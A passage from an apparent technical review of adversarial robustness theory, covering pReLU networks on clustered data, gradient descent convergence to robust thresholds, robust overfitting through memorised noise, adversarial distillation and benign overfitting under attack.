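In Li and Li's patch model, the gap in learning between strong and weak features also widened during training. Here all the centres are equally strong, and different neurons can end up at different centres.

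In 2024, Min and Vidal proved only part of this, for training examples exactly at the cluster centres. They conjectured that gradient flow leads to class averages when p = 1 and to individual centres when p is at least 3 but not too large. Simulations with ten clusters supported both claims. Li and colleagues then proved the conjecture for p = 1 with fixed output weights, and in 2025 Min and Vidal proved that networks with p above 2 learn individual centres.

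The 2025 theorem covers ordinary training with squared loss, without adversarial examples. In the first phase, while the weights are tiny, each neuron turns towards the centre closest to it. In the second, the neurons grow until each centre's group of neurons has a combined squared length close to 1. As the noise shrinks, the attack length that the trained network withstands approaches √2/2, the limit for any classifier.

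The theorem assumes that every neuron starts clearly closer to one centre than to the others, and that every centre has at least one such neuron. A random start in high dimensions does not satisfy this, because each neuron is almost perpendicular to all the centres. The initial weights must also be extremely small. With ten clusters and noise a tenth as long as the centres, the required scale is about 10⁻⁸⁰, ignoring constants. In simulations, a random start at a scale of 10⁻⁷ led to the same robust network, although the neurons took longer to align.

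Other changes to the network did not have this effect. On data with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, Min and Vidal found that an ordinary ReLU network, a four-layer network, a tanh network and a linear classifier were all much less robust than a pReLU network with p = 3. An ordinary cubed ReLU, without the division by ‖w‖², also failed to become robust. It can represent the same functions as the pReLU network, so the difference must come from how training moves the weights. Even the pReLU network failed to become robust when its initial weights were large.

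Min and Vidal's 2024 experiments used two real datasets. Networks learned to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, and to sort Caltech-256 images into ten arbitrary groups of classes using features from a pretrained network. On both tasks, pReLU networks were more robust than ReLU networks and slightly or clearly more accurate on ordinary inputs.

The cluster model cannot fully explain these gains. The neurons trained on MNIST did not learn individual digits, and pReLU also improved robustness when the model had to name the digit, a task with no merged groups.

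### When the robust solution is the limit

In March 2026, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, examined a case in which the bias towards large margins does lead to the most robust classifier. They asked how quickly gradient descent gets there. The training data are two points on a line, −1 with a negative label and +1 with a positive one, and the network has two ReLU neurons:

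f(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂).

The most robust decision threshold is 0, at a distance of 1 from both points. Gradient descent with a fixed step size converges to this threshold from almost any start that classifies both points well enough, but the error remaining after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t.

In the later part of training, the threshold is at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

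The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the initial weights and is almost never zero, so the threshold can approach 0 only if the denominator keeps growing. The denominator does keep growing, but only logarithmically, because the exponential loss has a tiny gradient once the network classifies both points confidently, and each increase in the weights makes the next one smaller.

For example, suppose w₁ = 2.5, w₂ = −0.5, both biases are zero and the step size is 0.05. The threshold starts at 0. Since the negative point has the larger loss, its neuron grows faster, and the threshold moves to about 0.17 in the first 500 steps. It is still 0.12 after 20,000 steps and 0.065 after 20 million. Reaching 0.01 would take about 10⁴⁴ steps.

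Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow, which is true for reaching the exact optimum. But in this example the threshold always stays at least 0.83 from both training points, so the network always has at least 83% of the best possible robustness. In the cluster model with 100 centres, averaging loses about 86% of the best possible robustness.

Adversarial training does not remove the delay in linear models, where the rate that Feng and Paudice prove is also logarithmic. The squared loss in Min and Vidal's 2025 theorem avoids the delay because the weights only have to reach a fixed size.

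### Which assumptions change the outcome

The results for clustered data differ mainly in the activation function and the labels.

| Result | Activation and labels | Start and length of training | Attack length the network withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues | ReLU, two classes | Any start that reaches a loss below 1/n; unlimited time | At most of order 1/√k |
| Li and colleagues | ReLU, two classes | Small random start; limited number of steps | At most of order 1/√k |
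| Li and colleagues, cluster labels | ReLU with softmax, k clusters | Small random start; limited number of steps | A constant fraction of the centres' length |
| Min and Vidal, 2025 | pReLU with p > 2, two classes | Tiny start with a neuron near each centre; limited time | Close to 0.71 |

Training ReLU networks with two class labels for a shorter or longer time does not make them robust. With step size η, Li and colleagues' network is already fragile after on the order of 1/η steps, and Frei and colleagues show that fragility remains as training time goes to infinity. Min and Vidal's guarantee covers only a limited period after the network has fitted the data. They have not extended it to the logistic loss, under which the weights would keep growing.

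All of these theorems assume perpendicular or nearly perpendicular centres. When the centres within a class are similar, as when subclasses look alike, averaging leaves a model less vulnerable to an adversary than these theorems would predict. Suppose there are 100 clusters, centres with opposite labels are perpendicular, and centres with the same label have a cosine of 0.1 with each other. The distance from a centre to the summing rule's boundary is then 0.24, compared with 0.10 when all the centres are perpendicular. If the cosine is 0.5, the distance is 0.50.

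Similarity may also make averaging harder to avoid. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Simsek et al., 2025) studies regression without an adversary, where the target depends on k directions with equal inner products. When the inner product exceeds c/(c + k), for a constant c, the average of the directions changes from a saddle point, which training can leave, to a minimum, where it can get stuck. The threshold falls as k grows, so with many directions even slight similarity could be enough.

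## Memorised noise and robust overfitting

In the last three sections, networks became fragile by learning patterns that many inputs share. A network can also become fragile by fitting the random noise of individual training examples. In adversarial training, this leads to robust overfitting, where the network withstands nearly every attack on its training examples but its robust test error stays high or rises.

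Lee and Chung measured robust overfitting in ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Robust test accuracy fell from a peak of 44.6% to 37.7% at the end of training. Over that period, the networks lost robustness on 10.2% of the test images and gained it on 3.3%. They still classified more than 95% of the first group correctly without an attack, so the decision boundary had moved closer to those images without passing them.

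In their paper on robust overfitting, Li and Li prove that adversarial training can bring both standard test error and robust training error close to zero while robust test error stays at or above one half.

### What it costs to memorise robustly

Li and Li start with a network that has low standard error but little robustness, and assume that inputs from different classes are always more than 2ε apart. They turn the network into a classifier that is robust on the training set by giving every input within ε of a training example that example's label. For all other inputs, the classifier gives the original network's answer.

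No permitted perturbation can make this classifier err on a training example. Its standard error is no higher than the original network's, because any real input within the permitted distance of a training example belongs to the same class. But most new inputs lie far from every training example, and there the classifier still uses the original network, which is not robust.

For n examples of D numbers each, a ReLU network can approximate this rule with about nD more parameters than the original, up to logarithmic factors. Each example needs a subnetwork of roughly D parameters to compute its distance from the input, and two neurons to switch the stored label off when that distance exceeds ε. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nD is about 154 million.

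Robustness on fresh inputs can require far more parameters. Li and Li prove that for some distributions with well-separated classes, a ReLU network needs a number of parameters exponential in D to get its robust test error below a certain constant. They suggest that this difference in the number of parameters needed may lead adversarial training to memorise.

Their experiments confirm that robust memorisation requires capacity. The narrowest of four residual networks reached 64.2% robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10, and one ten times as wide reached 99.6%. On MNIST, the smallest networks were accurate after ordinary training but gave every image the same label after adversarial training.

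However, the exponential bound describes a worst case and has little bearing on images. It also cannot explain robust overfitting in Li and Li's own patch model, where one neuron pointing along the signal withstands the attack used in training.

### Signal first, noise later

In this patch model, one patch of each input is the signal yαu, where u is a unit vector. The other patches are Gaussian noise perpendicular to u, with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. Each neuron cubes its inner product with every patch, and the network adds up the cubes. The margin of training example i is

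without an attack: α³S + Mᵢ

under attack: (α − ε)³S + Mᵢ.

Here S is the sum of ⟨w_r, u⟩³ over the neurons, and Mᵢ is the contribution of the example's noise patches, multiplied by the example's label. The attack used in training can only shrink the signal, so it leaves Mᵢ unchanged. The attack's ℓ2 budget is so close to α that less than about 1/√d of the signal remains. With d = 10,000, this is less than about 1%, and cubing reduces the signal's contribution to the margin to less than about a millionth of its original size.

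The loss combines unperturbed and attacked examples, and training passes through three phases. At first the learned signal grows fastest, because all the examples share the signal and their gradients add up. Nearly all of this growth comes from the unperturbed examples, since the attacked ones contain almost no signal. Soon α³S is large enough for the network to classify unperturbed inputs correctly.

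The model's response to the signal then stops growing. The unperturbed examples have small losses, so they contribute little to further steps. The attacked examples still have margins near zero, but a stronger response to the signal would hardly raise those margins.

In the third phase, the network lowers the loss on the attacked examples by increasing Mᵢ. Each step adds a little of an example's own noise to the neurons, until this noise alone is enough to classify the attacked example correctly.

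The order of these events follows from two growth rates. While the weights are small, a gradient step changes a neuron's responses by

change in ⟨w, u⟩ = c·α³·⟨w, u⟩²

change in yᵢ⟨w, ξᵢ⟩ = c·(σ²d/n)·⟨w, ξᵢ⟩²,

where ξᵢ is a noise patch of example i and c is proportional to the step size. The factor σ²d is the squared length of the noise patch. The division by n reflects that each example makes up only 1/n of the average loss and shares its noise with no other example.

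A quantity z that grows by kz² per step takes about 1/(kz₀) steps to become large, where z₀ is its starting value. If the initial weights have standard deviation σ₀, the starting value is about σ₀ for the signal and σ₀σ√d for the noise. Memorising the noise therefore takes longer than learning the signal by a factor of about

n·(α/(σ√d))³ = n·SNR³.

The same quantity, with a general power in place of 3, determines whether the network of Cao and colleagues learns the signal faster than it memorises the noise. The network can learn the signal first even when the signal is much shorter than the noise. With 1,000 examples, an SNR of 0.2 and a power of 3, the quantity is 8.

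This calculation gives the unperturbed examples full weight. If they make up only a fraction of the loss, the factor shrinks in proportion. Li and Li's theorem requires some weight on unperturbed examples. If training used only attacked examples, with the same budget, the signal would grow more slowly by a factor of at least d^1.5, and the network might memorise the noise first.

### Why half of the attacked test inputs fail

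On a fresh input, memorised noise adds only a small random term to the margin. Suppose one neuron has stored the noise of all n training examples and responds to each with a value of 1. Its response to fresh noise is then about √(n/d), with a random sign. For n = 100 and d = 10,000, the response is about 0.1, or 0.001 after cubing.

If the unperturbed signal contributes 1 to the margin, it easily outweighs this noise, so the standard error is low. Under attack, the signal contributes about a millionth, so the noise determines the prediction, which is wrong about half the time.

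This explanation holds only if the attack removes nearly all of the signal. With a budget of half the signal strength, the attacked signal would still contribute 0.125, and shrinking it would almost never change a prediction. The network could also fit the training examples using the remaining signal, so it would not need to memorise them.

Li and Li also ran a small version of the model with ten neurons, 20 training examples and two patches of 100 numbers each. The network classified every training example correctly with and without an attack. On test inputs, it had 98.5% standard accuracy but only 17.5% robust accuracy. It learned the signal before the noise, as in the theorem. In this experiment n·SNR³ is 20, but the unperturbed examples made up only a tenth of the loss, so the predicted delay is a factor of about 2.

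The low robust accuracy of 17.5% is hard to interpret because the signal strength and the adversary's budget were both 10. The adversary could erase the signal completely, so no classifier could have had a robust accuracy above 50%. Erasing the signal alone would not lower accuracy to 17.5%, since the classifier would still be right about half the time based on the fresh noise. The attack used in this test must have changed the noise patches too.

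If the adversary has that freedom, the theorem's bound of one half holds for any network of this form, however it was trained. Given two inputs with the same noise and opposite signals, the adversary can mix the signal patch with a noise patch so that both inputs contain the same patches in a different order. The network adds up its patches, so it gives both inputs the same score and misclassifies one of them.

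This requires a perturbation of length √((α² + σ²d)/2), which is about 0.71α when the signal is much longer than the noise, as the theorem assumes. The theorem's budget is larger, at nearly α, so we can learn about training only from its result for the narrower attack on the signal alone. A network that had learned only the signal would withstand that attack.

### A few examples the network cannot represent

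Lee and Chung's theorem covers an ℓ∞ attack budget well below α, which leaves most of the signal in place. Their patch model has two signal directions. Most training examples contain the first, which the network can learn. The others, which Lee and Chung call unlearnable, contain the second. The network's weights must stay perpendicular to this second direction, a constraint that models a limit on what a small network can represent. The network again sums cubed responses, but it trains only on attacked examples.

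If every training example is learnable, adversarial training brings the robust test error close to zero. The attacked examples still contain enough signal for the network to fit them, so their losses fall before the network memorises any noise.

A few unlearnable examples are enough to reverse this result. Their number has to exceed a constant but need not grow faster than log d. The network still learns the signal of the other examples on the same time scale. But the loss on the unlearnable examples stays large, and the network can lower it only by memorising their noise. Once it does, the robust test error is at least about one half.

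This error counts only test inputs with the learnable signal. A single memorised training example can therefore make the network fragile on inputs that it would otherwise classify robustly. The adversary attacks such an input by adding the memorised noise to the input's noise patches, with the sign that favours the wrong class.

Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 1, α = 100 and ε = 12. The largest coordinate of a noise patch is about 4, so the adversary can add three times the memorised noise. If a neuron responds to the original noise with 1, it responds to this perturbation with 3. After cubing, this lowers the margin by 27. A signal that contributed 1 before the attack still contributes 0.68, so the prediction is wrong. If the model had not memorised the noise, the same budget would have little effect, provided the random initial weights were small enough.

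In Lee and Chung's simulation, robust test accuracy collapsed as the share of unlearnable examples rose, while robust training accuracy reached 100%. They used n = 200 examples in d = 100 dimensions, although the theorem requires d to be at least of order n². The effect therefore seems to occur under weaker conditions than the theorem assumes.

The two theorems give different answers about which training examples cause the problem, mainly because of the budget.

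| | Li and Li | Lee and Chung |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | ℓ2, almost equal to the signal strength | ℓ∞, well below the signal strength |
| Signal left under attack | Less than about 1/√d | Most of it |
| Examples the network must memorise | All of them | Only the unlearnable ones |
| Test attack used in the proof | Shrinks the signal | Adds memorised noise |

If the adversary has removed the signal from a training example, or the network cannot represent that signal, the network can fit the attacked example only through its noise. Li and Li's result therefore doesn't imply that adversarial training overfits whenever there is noise. Lee and Chung prove the opposite for cases where the signal survives the attack and the network can represent it.

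### What the training attack leaves out

In both theorems, the training attack can change only the signal patch. Lee and Chung adopt this restriction from Li and Li and argue that failure even in this idealised setting must come from the unlearnable examples. But the restriction also makes memorisation easier, because the training attack never changes the noise that the network memorises.

Lee and Chung's budget is larger than every coordinate of the noise, so an unrestricted adversary could set all the noise patches of a training example to zero. The network would then have a score of zero on an unlearnable example. Memorising the noise could not produce a correct answer under attack, and the theorem's mechanism would fail. In high dimensions, Li and Li's budget is also large enough to erase both the noise patches and nearly all of the signal.

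The robust test error in Lee and Chung's theorem, by contrast, allows perturbations of every patch, and the proof depends on this. Part of the gap between training and test performance in their model therefore comes from a stronger attack at test time. If the test attack could change only the signal, the memorised noise would do little harm, because most of the signal would remain.

Real networks can memorise without this restriction. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gave CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained a wide residual network against attacks on all pixels. With TRADES, the network reached almost 100% robust training accuracy. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout made little difference to its ability to memorise.

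Standard adversarial training failed to fit the random labels in the same experiment. Dong and colleagues traced this failure to gradients that are unstable because a small change in the weights can abruptly change the worst perturbation. Training succeeded when they began with the loss on unperturbed images and gradually shifted to the loss on attacked ones. TRADES also fitted the unperturbed images before the attacked ones.

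An image must therefore have individual details that survive a perturbation within the budget of 8/255, unlike the noise in the two patch models. This is plausible because images usually differ from one another by much more than the budget. The theorems show why a network would start to rely on such details, but a model in which the details survive an unrestricted attack would need a different kind of noise or a smaller budget.

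### Unlearnable images

On CIFAR-10, the unlearnable examples are the training images that all 60 networks of one design misclassified under attack. Lee and Chung trained the 60 networks using six methods, with ten random starts each, and attacked the images at the point where each network's robust test accuracy peaked. Larger networks had fewer unlearnable examples.

| Network | Unlearnable images out of 50,000 | Share |
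|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 18.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% |

Lee and Chung conclude that the larger networks can represent robust features that the smaller ones cannot. The larger networks may instead have memorised more of the images by the time their robust test accuracy peaked. The counts come from training images, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

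Shuffling labels gives better evidence that memorising the unlearnable images is harmful. When Lee and Chung randomly reassigned these images' labels, a ResNet-18 still fitted nearly all of the images under attack, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell almost exactly as it had with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of as many learnable images lowered test performance considerably. The correct labels of the unlearnable images therefore seem to add almost nothing to robustness on new images.

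Lee and Chung also built training sets in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. The gap between robust training and test accuracy widened as the share of unlearnable images rose. However, a network trained on the same images with less confident labels kept a stable robust test accuracy. The main problem therefore seems to be training the network to answer confidently on images it cannot classify robustly, rather than the loss of learnable images.

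Dong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Some images lie close to the boundary between classes, so a network should be uncertain about them once an adversary has moved them. Ordinary labels still give one class full probability, so the network has to memorise these images to match their labels. They added a penalty on overconfident predictions, which largely eliminated robust overfitting. Their explanation requires only that an image's label is too certain for the attacked version, so it holds even without a feature that a larger network could learn.

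### Confident and uncertain teachers

Less confident labels can come from another network. In adversarial distillation, a robust teacher network assigns probabilities to the classes, and a student network learns to reproduce them on attacked inputs. The aim is usually to transfer a large network's robustness to a smaller one, but more robust teachers sometimes produce less robust students.

Lee and Chung explain this by the teacher's confidence on examples the student cannot learn. Suppose there are two classes, the teacher gives the correct one probability p, and the student's score is still near zero. The loss then pushes the student's score towards the correct class with strength p − 1/2. This strength is 0.5 for an ordinary label, which has p = 1, 0.49 for a teacher with p = 0.99, and zero for a teacher with p = 0.5.

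In their patch model, a teacher that can use the second signal direction is confident on the unlearnable examples. Its student memorises the noise, as in adversarial training, and has a robust test error of at least about one half. A teacher that does not use this direction gives both classes a probability of 1/2 on these examples, and its student's robust test error goes to zero. Both teachers are confident on the learnable examples, so both students learn the first signal.

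The guarantee for the uncertain teacher covers a limited training time, but this is longer than the time needed to memorise noise under a confident teacher. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is longer by a factor of

1 / (mP·(σ₀σ√d)³)

for m neurons and P patches. With the values in Lee and Chung's simulation, the factor is about 49.

The CIFAR-10 experiment compared two teachers across five distillation methods. The entropy of a teacher's predictions measures its uncertainty on the unlearnable images. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 2.3 when all ten classes are equally likely. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, measures robustness. The student figures are averages over the five methods.

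| | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | 66.10% | 57.71% |
| Student's standard accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |
| Student's AutoAttack accuracy | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Student's gap between robust training and test accuracy | 53.20 points | 28.13 points |
| Fall in the student's robust test accuracy from its peak | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

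The uncertain teacher was 8.4 points less robust than the confident one, but its students were 9.9 points more robust than the confident teacher's students. They were also slightly more accurate on ordinary images. Across a wider set of 19 robust teachers, the student's robustness was closely related to the teacher's entropy on these images, while the teacher's own robustness predicted it poorly.

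The effect of the perturbation budget also matched the explanation. The next table compares ResNet-18 students of two teachers, one with an entropy of 1.906 and the other with an entropy of 0.198, at different budgets.

| Budget | Unlearnable images for ResNet-18 | Robust accuracy, uncertain teacher | Robust accuracy, confident teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.2% | 79.5% |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.0% | 65.5% |
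| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.4% | 52.3% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.5% | 41.9% |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.1% | 35.3% |

The choice of teacher made little difference when almost no images were unlearnable. The difference grew to 13.6 points at a budget of 8/255 and was slightly smaller at 10/255.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the unlearnable images, because a teacher that is uncertain about them may give less confident labels throughout the training set. Lee and Chung's self-distillation experiments also suggest that a teacher can cause harm without having features that the student lacks. Their teacher and student were both ResNet-18 networks. A teacher saved at its peak robust test accuracy reduced the student's overfitting, while the same network saved at the end of training increased it.

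By the end of training, the teacher had fitted its training images much more closely, so it could be confident about images it had only memorised. The student would then have to memorise them too, even though both networks could represent the same features. Softening one teacher's labels only on the unlearnable images would test more directly whether confidence on those images causes the damage.

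## When fitting noisy training data is harmless to robustness

Memorising noise does not always make a classifier fragile. A classifier can fit every training example, including those with wrong labels, and still have almost the lowest possible test error. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) calls this benign overfitting, provided that no classifier of the same kind has a test error near zero.

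Suppose a random 10% of labels are wrong in both the training and test data. No rule can predict which ones, so the lowest possible standard error is 10%. Overfitting is benign if a classifier that fits every wrong training label still errs on only slightly more than 10% of new inputs. To be harmless to robustness, overfitting must also leave the classifier's error under attack, its robust test error, near the lowest possible value. Some theorems show that a classifier can fit the noise and meet this condition, while others show that fitting the noise ruins robustness.

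### How a wrong label can do little harm

In the Gaussian mixture with σ = 1, a simple classifier uses the average of yᵢxᵢ as its weight vector, which is the direction of gradient descent's first step from zero. With 100 examples in 100,000 dimensions, each example's own noise adds about 100,000/100 = 1,000 to its margin. If the signal has length 20 and 10% of the labels are wrong, the signal adds 320 to the margin of a correctly labelled example and subtracts 320 from that of a mislabelled one. The margins are then about 1,320 and 680, so the classifier fits every label, including the wrong ones.

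On a new input, the signal still contributes 320, but the memorised noise contributes only a random term with a standard deviation of 35. The standard test error is therefore 10%, and almost all of it comes from wrong test labels.

The weight vector also has length 35, so an ℓ2 attack of length ε lowers the margin by 35ε. At ε = 5 the robust error is still about 10%, but at ε = 10 it is 85%, although the classifier still fits every training example under attack. A classifier pointing exactly along the signal would have a robust error of 10% at both values of ε. Memorisation is therefore harmless here when the attack is a quarter of the signal's length, but not when it is half.

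### Linear classifiers with flipped labels

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*. Their data come from a mixture like the one above, with a fraction η of the labels wrong. The theorem requires the number of dimensions to exceed a constant times both n‖μ‖₂² and n² log n. The signal must satisfy ‖μ‖₂² ≥ C·log n and be long enough relative to the attack budget. The budget must be below a constant and small enough for a linear classifier to separate the training data under attack.

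After long adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of ε, the robust test error is at most

η + exp( −c·[ (‖μ‖₂² − 4ε‖μ‖₂) / ((C + ε)√d) − ε ]² ).

The standard error has the same bound without the final −ε. If n stays fixed and ‖μ‖₂ grows faster than d^(1/4), but no faster than √d, both bounds approach η. The exponent is 1/4 because the signal contributes ‖μ‖₂² to the score, while the memorised noise contributes a random term of order √d.

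For attacks in an ℓp norm with p above 2, the final term is larger, and it approaches ε√d as the norm approaches ℓ∞.

Chen, Cao and Gu tested the prediction with 50 training examples and 10% wrong labels. When the signal's length was d^0.3 or d^0.4, standard and robust test error both fell towards 10% as the dimension d grew. At d^0.2, they fell at first and then rose. However, the perturbation budgets were very small. The ℓ2 budget was 0.1, while a signal of length d^0.3 is about 7.9 long in 1,000 dimensions. In supplementary experiments, Chen, Cao and Gu (2023) found similar trends for two-layer ReLU networks.

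Wang, Zhang and Arora object that this work never shows that the trained classifier has a small robust training error, so it may not be overfitting. However, the weights converge to the direction with the largest margin under attack, and that margin is positive if the budget is strictly below the separation limit. In that case, the classifier must eventually fit every attacked training example, which brings its robust training error to zero.

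### Two-layer networks

Wang, Zhang and Arora extend the result to two-layer networks with smooth or ReLU-like activations. They again require d to exceed a constant times n‖μ‖₂² and n² log n, with a small share of wrong labels. Smooth activations also need ‖μ‖₂⁴ to exceed a constant times d, while the other activations need it to exceed a constant times d/n, up to logarithms. Adversarial training then reaches zero robust training error, with test errors of at most

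standard: η + 2exp( −c·n‖μ‖₂⁴/d )

robust: η + 2exp( −c·‖μ‖₂²·[ √(n·SNR²)/C − ε/‖μ‖₂ ]² ).

The robust bound holds when the bracket is positive, that is, when ε/‖μ‖₂ is below √(n·SNR²)/C. The averaging example shows where this limit comes from. If we ignore the wrong labels, the memorised noise gives the weight vector a length of about √(d/n), so an attack needs a length of about ‖μ‖₂²/√(d/n) to cancel the signal. Dividing this by the signal's length, ‖μ‖₂, gives √(n·SNR²).

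But a model can fit a wrong label only if the noise in that example outweighs the signal, which keeps n·SNR² below a constant. The theorem therefore guarantees robustness only to attacks up to a modest fraction of the signal, and Wang, Zhang and Arora leave stronger attacks as an open problem. They prove that every classifier has a robust error of at least 50% when the attack budget is ‖μ‖₂ or more.

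The perturbation budget used in training can be much larger than the budget to which the trained network is robust. Even when the training budget equals ‖μ‖₂, the standard error has the same bound as after ordinary training. The network initially outputs zero everywhere, so the first step uses unperturbed examples, and after this step the network already fits all the training labels. The first update is much larger than the initial weights, which takes the network out of the lazy regime.

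In their experiments, a network with 1,000 neurons learned from 100 examples, 10% of them mislabelled, and fitted every training label under attack. Its robust test error fell to about 10% in the favourable settings. The error was higher with a weaker signal, more dimensions or a larger attack budget, which ranged from 5% to 15% of the signal's length. Some runs had only 500 to 1,500 dimensions, well below n² = 10,000, so the theorem's conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

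### A simplified vision transformer

In April 2026, Zhang, Ding and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified vision transformer. They flip no labels, and each input has one signal patch and M − 1 noise patches. A perfect rule exists, so the second of the three conditions fails. They use "benign overfitting" more loosely to mean that the network brings its robust training loss close to zero on noisy inputs and still has a small test error.

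The network has an attention layer, which computes a weighted average of the patches, with weights that depend on the patches themselves. A fixed linear layer turns the result into a score. The adversary can move each patch by an ℓ2 distance of τ. If training succeeds, the bounds are

standard test error ≤ exp( −C·d·SNR² )

robust test error ≤ exp( −C·d·SNR²·(1 − τ/‖μ‖₂)² ).

The product d·SNR² equals ‖μ‖₂²/σ², so the exponent depends on the size of the signal relative to the noise along a single direction. If C·d·SNR² is 8, the standard bound is e⁻⁸, or 0.03%. A budget of 5% of the signal raises the robust bound to 0.07%. A budget of half the signal divides the exponent by four, which raises the robust bound to e⁻², or 13.5%.

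How the network learns depends on the budget:

- **Small budgets**, up to about ‖μ‖₂ divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width. Training proceeds much as it would without an attack. Attention shifts towards the signal patch, which strengthens the gradients from the signal and shifts attention further. The theorem requires n·SNR² to be at least a constant.
- **Moderate budgets**, up to a constant times ‖μ‖₂. The perturbations cancel the difference between the updates for signal and noise, so every patch keeps a weight of about 1/M. The transformer becomes a linear model, needs M times as many training steps, and requires n·SNR² to be at least of order one over the target training loss.
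- **Budgets of ‖μ‖₂ or more**. Every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

The robust bound is too optimistic when applied literally to moderate budgets. With uniform attention, the adversary can lower the score through all M patches at once. Because the two class signals are perpendicular, a linear model can withstand a shift of at most ‖μ‖₂/(√2·M) per patch. For two patches, that is 35% of the signal's norm, so the 13.5% bound cannot hold when the budget is half the norm. The theorem can still hold because it treats M as a constant and does not specify the constant in the budget limit.

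The 25% in the last case can also be raised, because a budget of 0.71‖μ‖₂ already forces a robust error of at least 50%, as with clustered data.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues trained the model on 2 to 22 synthetic examples with SNRs from 0.16 to 16 and a budget of 5% of the signal. A boundary of the form n·SNR² = constant separated high from low test accuracy, as the theorem predicts. At a low SNR, the network still fitted its training data, but its robust accuracy did not rise consistently. Experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet showed the same pattern, including with a standard-sized transformer. In these experiments, they scaled every image to length 5 and added Gaussian noise to control the SNR, so the tests provide little evidence about noise that occurs naturally in images.

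### When a wrong label is within reach

The negative results begin with a geometric argument in *How benign is benign overfitting?* Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) assume that most inputs lie in a limited number of balls of radius ρ, each containing inputs of only one class. With enough training examples, every ball contains at least one mislabeled example. A classifier that fits the wrong label errs at that point, and every other input in the ball is at most 2ρ away. An adversary who can move inputs by up to 2ρ can therefore cause errors on every input in the balls. This holds for any classifier that fits the wrong labels, whatever its form or training method.

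For example, suppose ten equally likely balls together contain all the inputs, and 1% of the training labels are wrong. About 7,000 examples are enough for every ball to contain a wrong label with 99% probability. Robust error is then 100% at a budget of 2ρ. Standard error can still be zero, because the classifier may be wrong only at the mislabelled points.

This does not contradict the positive theorems, because their data are too spread out. In the example with 100,000 dimensions, two inputs of the same class are typically 447 apart, while the classifier withstands attacks of length 5. A small collection of balls can cover such data only if the balls are large enough to contain both classes. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks assumes many more dimensions than examples.

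Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study the opposite case, where the dimension stays fixed and the training set grows. Without an attack, fitting the labels exactly need not make the error fall more slowly. Under attack, every method that fits the labels exactly has an additional error equal to the average, over inputs, of the largest squared label noise among the training examples within the adversary's reach. This error grows with more data, because more of it falls within the adversary's reach, and Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. With Gaussian noise, the largest of 10 noise values is typically 1.8 standard deviations, and the largest of 1,000 is typically 3.4.

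Sanyal and colleagues also made 4,000 noisy copies of two MNIST digits, flipped some of the labels and trained a network until it fitted them all. With a noise variance of 1, standard error stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates where robust error rose sharply. The attack was too small to move inputs close to mislabelled examples in input space, since the noisy copies are about 40 apart in ℓ2 distance and an ℓ∞ attack of 64/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 7. But the attacked inputs did lie close to mislabelled examples in the network's internal representation, so the network may have mapped them close enough together for the attack to work.

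Adversarial training fits fewer wrong labels than ordinary training. When Sanyal and colleagues gave 15% of MNIST training images random labels, an ordinary network fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But about 8,100 of the 9,000 randomly labelled images would have received a wrong label, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the wrong labels.

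They argue that robust training also ignores rare but correctly labelled images, which it cannot distinguish from errors, and that this lowers standard accuracy. ResNet-50 networks trained with different ℓ2 budgets had these accuracies on unperturbed images:

| Training budget | Test accuracy | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.25% | 99.98% |
| 0.25 | 92.77% | 97.23% |
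| 1.0 | 81.62% | 86.03% |

At the largest budget, both accuracies fell by about 14 points, as expected if the network failed to fit some kinds of image at all. The misclassified training images were also unusually hard to predict from the rest of the data. But failure to fit the training images cannot be the only cause of lower accuracy, because the CIFAR-10 network in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* fitted every training image and still lost almost 8 points of test accuracy.

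### What an exact fit costs in regression

In high-dimensional regression, an exact fit can be harmful even when an adversary cannot move a test input to a wrongly labelled training point. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, analyse the minimum-norm fit when inputs have a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. As the number of training examples n grows, the standard error in excess of the label noise goes to zero, but the robust error goes to infinity for any fixed ℓ2 budget, even though the true function is robust. For the robust error to diverge, the variance of the label noise must be large compared with the total variance of the weak directions divided by n.

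Suppose one coordinate has variance 1 and a million others have variance 0.000001 each. The label is the first coordinate plus noise of variance 1, and there are 100 training examples. To reproduce the label noise, the fit has to use the weak coordinates, where each example has a nearly unique pattern. These patterns have a length of only about 1, so matching 100 noise values takes a coefficient vector of length 10. On a fresh input, the weak coordinates have almost no effect because they don't match any memorised pattern. But an adversary who can move the input a distance ε can change the prediction by 10ε, compared with ε for the true function.

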